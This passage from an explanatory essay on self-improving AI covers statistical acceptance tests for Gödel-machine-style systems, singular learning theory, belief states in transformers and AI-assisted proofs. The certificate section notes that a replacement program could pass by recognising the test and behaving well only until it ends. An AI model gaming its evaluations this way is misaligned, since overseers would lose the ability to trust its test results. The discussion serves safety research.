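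They also ran it on a real network trained to recognise 100 kinds of image. At each attempt, a script trained three copies with different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and proposed the best. The first proposal corrected 3,941 of the old network's errors and introduced 954 new ones. The system adopted it, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.36% to 77.35%. A copy trained with the old learning rate reached 68.76%, so part of the gain came from training for longer. The second proposal had looked slightly better in development, but it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, and the system rejected it. The revised paper no longer counts some earlier experiments, including one on landing a simulated spacecraft, as certified improvements.

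This is the only one of the three systems with a guarantee about the changes it adopts. Because the system fixes the candidate before drawing the test tasks, the guarantee holds without the limit on reachable rules that the capacity theorem requires. But it does not ensure that the system will find any improvement, and it covers only the average score on the declared tasks. A replacement can therefore pass if it does well on average but very badly on rare occasions, or if it recognises the test and behaves well only until the test ends.

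The system also cannot rewrite its own test, whereas the original Gödel machine could in principle rewrite even its proof searcher. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only a bounded amount of evidence, the expected number of accepted changes over all time is finite. The changes therefore eventually stop, as they do with the chain of ever weaker proof systems, unless later tests can gather more evidence.

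### Measuring what a network has learned

All three systems either leave the inside of the language model unchanged or treat the model as a black box. If a self-improving AI retrained its own network, a test score would not show what had changed inside. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers one way to measure such changes.

The theory imagines a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all possible settings $w$ of a network's weights, with prior $\varphi(w)$. If $L_n(w)$ is the average log loss of a setting on $n$ examples, measured with natural logarithms, the Bayesian's total loss is the free energy

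$$F_n = -\ln \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-n L_n(w)}\, dw$$

For large $n$, and leaving out smaller terms, Watanabe proved that

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting. The first part measures how well the network can fit the data. The second is a penalty for complexity, much like the length of the true program in Solomonoff's bound. The number $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient.

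The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. The share of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If a single weight $w$ adds a loss of $w^2$, it must lie within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If it adds $w^4$, the loss is flatter near zero and $\lambda$ is 1/4. In ordinary statistical models each parameter contributes 1/2. Neural networks usually have a coefficient lower than half their number of parameters, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

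The formula predicts sudden changes as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has $\lambda = 10$, while another has $\lambda = 30$ but a loss lower by 0.01 per example. The better fit outweighs the extra complexity when $0.01n > 20 \ln n$, which is true above about 20,000 examples. With fewer examples, a Bayesian learner favours the simpler solution.

In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate the coefficient for a trained network. A program makes small random changes to the weights, staying near the trained setting and favouring low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average:

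$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\text{average loss nearby} - L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The estimates came close to the known values for a simple kind of network in which mathematicians can calculate them exactly.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then measured the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. It rose steeply while the model learned which words commonly follow each other, and then longer phrases. It dipped slightly as parts of the model began to attend to the previous word, and rose again when the model learned to continue patterns that had appeared earlier in the same text. These stages were much less clear from the loss curve alone. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested larger language models and found that the coefficient closely tracked how far a model's weights can be compressed before its predictions get worse.

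The coefficient is attractive for studying self-improvement because, unlike the VC dimension, it describes the solution that training has reached. A developer might use it to notice that retraining had reorganised a network even though its test scores stayed the same.

None of the networks in these experiments modified itself. The coefficient is a single number, so a network that delivers parcels and one that minimises mileage could have the same value. Watanabe's formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a great deal of data, while real training follows a single path through the weights. Joar Skalse has argued that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise well, because a solution with a low coefficient need not be the true one.

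### Belief states inside a transformer

The agents in earlier sections have beliefs by definition. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues looked for something similar inside a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

They generated sequences of symbols from a small machine with three hidden states. The network saw only the symbols. To predict them as well as possible, an observer has to keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule. For a simpler example, take a delivery van that is either healthy or faulty. It reports an error on 80% of days when faulty and 10% when healthy, and the observer thinks a fault has a probability of 0.2. After an error report, that probability rises to

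$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal in this triangle, and the fractal is intricate enough to be hard to mistake for another pattern.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the mapped activity reproduced the fractal. In a second experiment, with a different machine, some belief states led to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions later on. The network's internal activity also distinguished these states, so it was storing more than its prediction for the next symbol.

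One doubt is that a transformer looks at all the earlier symbols in parallel, rather than processing the sequence step by step as Bayes' rule would suggest. In a 2025 follow-up, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how this restricts the updates a single layer can make, and found the predicted distortions in trained networks. Their co-author Daniel Filan had also worked on the 2016 theorems about self-modifying agents.

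These experiments show that "belief" can refer to something measurable in a network, at least when researchers know the process that generated the data. They don't show that a network has beliefs about itself or its successor, or uses such beliefs to choose between the two. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the method doesn't extend directly to a commercial language model. A network with good internal probabilities may also still give incoherent answers, as the tests of language models showed.

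### The dispute over usefulness

Little of the more abstract work appears in these systems. None of the three Gödel machines uses logical inductors, updateless decision theory or credal sets. Their idea of an acceptance rule comes from Schmidhuber, and most of the rest comes from statistics and software engineering.

This may be partly because trained networks differ from the agents in the theorems. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its code because it is instructed to, and it never compares the expected utility of all its possible successors. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the network need not end up pursuing reward. If he is right, the proof that a hedonistic agent will rewrite its utility function cannot be applied to a trained network until someone shows that the network evaluates its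 future as that agent does.

The other complaint is that the theory will not be ready in time. MIRI, where much of it began, announced a change of strategy in January 2024. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough to prevent a catastrophe, so they made policy and public communication their priorities. Later that year MIRI parted with its team working on the foundations of agency, though several of the researchers have continued elsewhere. These decisions are evidence that people who knew the work well did not expect it to be ready in time. But MIRI was just as pessimistic about other approaches, so the decisions do not show that the theorems are wrong or that the problems have gone away.

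Defenders say that tests cannot replace theory for systems more capable than those tested. Demski argues that a safety technique is "only as good as its safety argument", and that making such an argument means listing the assumptions and connecting them rigorously to the conclusion. He considers it impossible to prove absolute safety from no assumptions, and does not ask for that. His main reason for wanting this rigor is that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable empirical patterns, often deliberately. He expects the research, if it goes well, to yield advice for engineers who build systems such as language models.

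The Statistical Gödel Machine illustrates his point. Its certificate is valid only while the tests resemble the tasks that follow, and a program with a reason to pass can exploit any difference between them. More test data would not show whether performance in the tests predicts behaviour afterwards. Showing that requires an argument about the program's incentives or its inner workings.

But this supports the need for some theory more than it supports the existing theories. The 2025 trust theorems assume that an agent knows how good its later choices will be, and engineers cannot check whether this holds for a language model. Singular learning theory and the belief-state experiments start from real networks and give researchers something to measure, though so far they reveal much less about trust or goals. It seems reasonable to expect useful results from connecting this work with the trust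 theorems, but it is too early to say whether they will arrive before developers need them.

### Can AI speed up the theory?

If the theory is developing too slowly, AI might help to write it. Demski has been sceptical because language models tend to produce proofs that look good at the expense of being correct. He called them worse than useless for this, since finding the error can take an expert longer than working without help. But he thought models less prone to inventing proofs could be useful for his own research on trust.

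Evidence from 2026 suggests this obstacle is shrinking. In the clearest case in this field, GPT-6 Astra improved a regret bound for robust bandits with the help of Kosoy and Pathak's notes. The model had a precise problem, a weaker proof to start from, and two specialists who could judge the answer.

Computers can also check proofs. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a false proof fails however convincing it sounds. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, settled a problem about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier.

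In that case, Erdős's original wording did not quite capture the question he seems to have intended, and mathematicians had to reconstruct that question before a solution could count. Lean can check that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one they need.

This matters more for theories of self-improvement than for number theory, because so much of the work is choosing definitions. Someone could write the 2025 trust theorems in Lean, and the checker would accept "Faith in Joint Argmax" as a premise without testing whether any real agent satisfies it. In the discussion with Demski, another participant was optimistic about AI proving theorems but much less so about AI finding good ways to formalise ideas. Demski replied that the two overlap, since a new proof often requires a new concept. Payor's chocolate problem shows how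 much can depend on the concept, since his proofs are only a few lines long and the progress came from changing the definition of a good successor.
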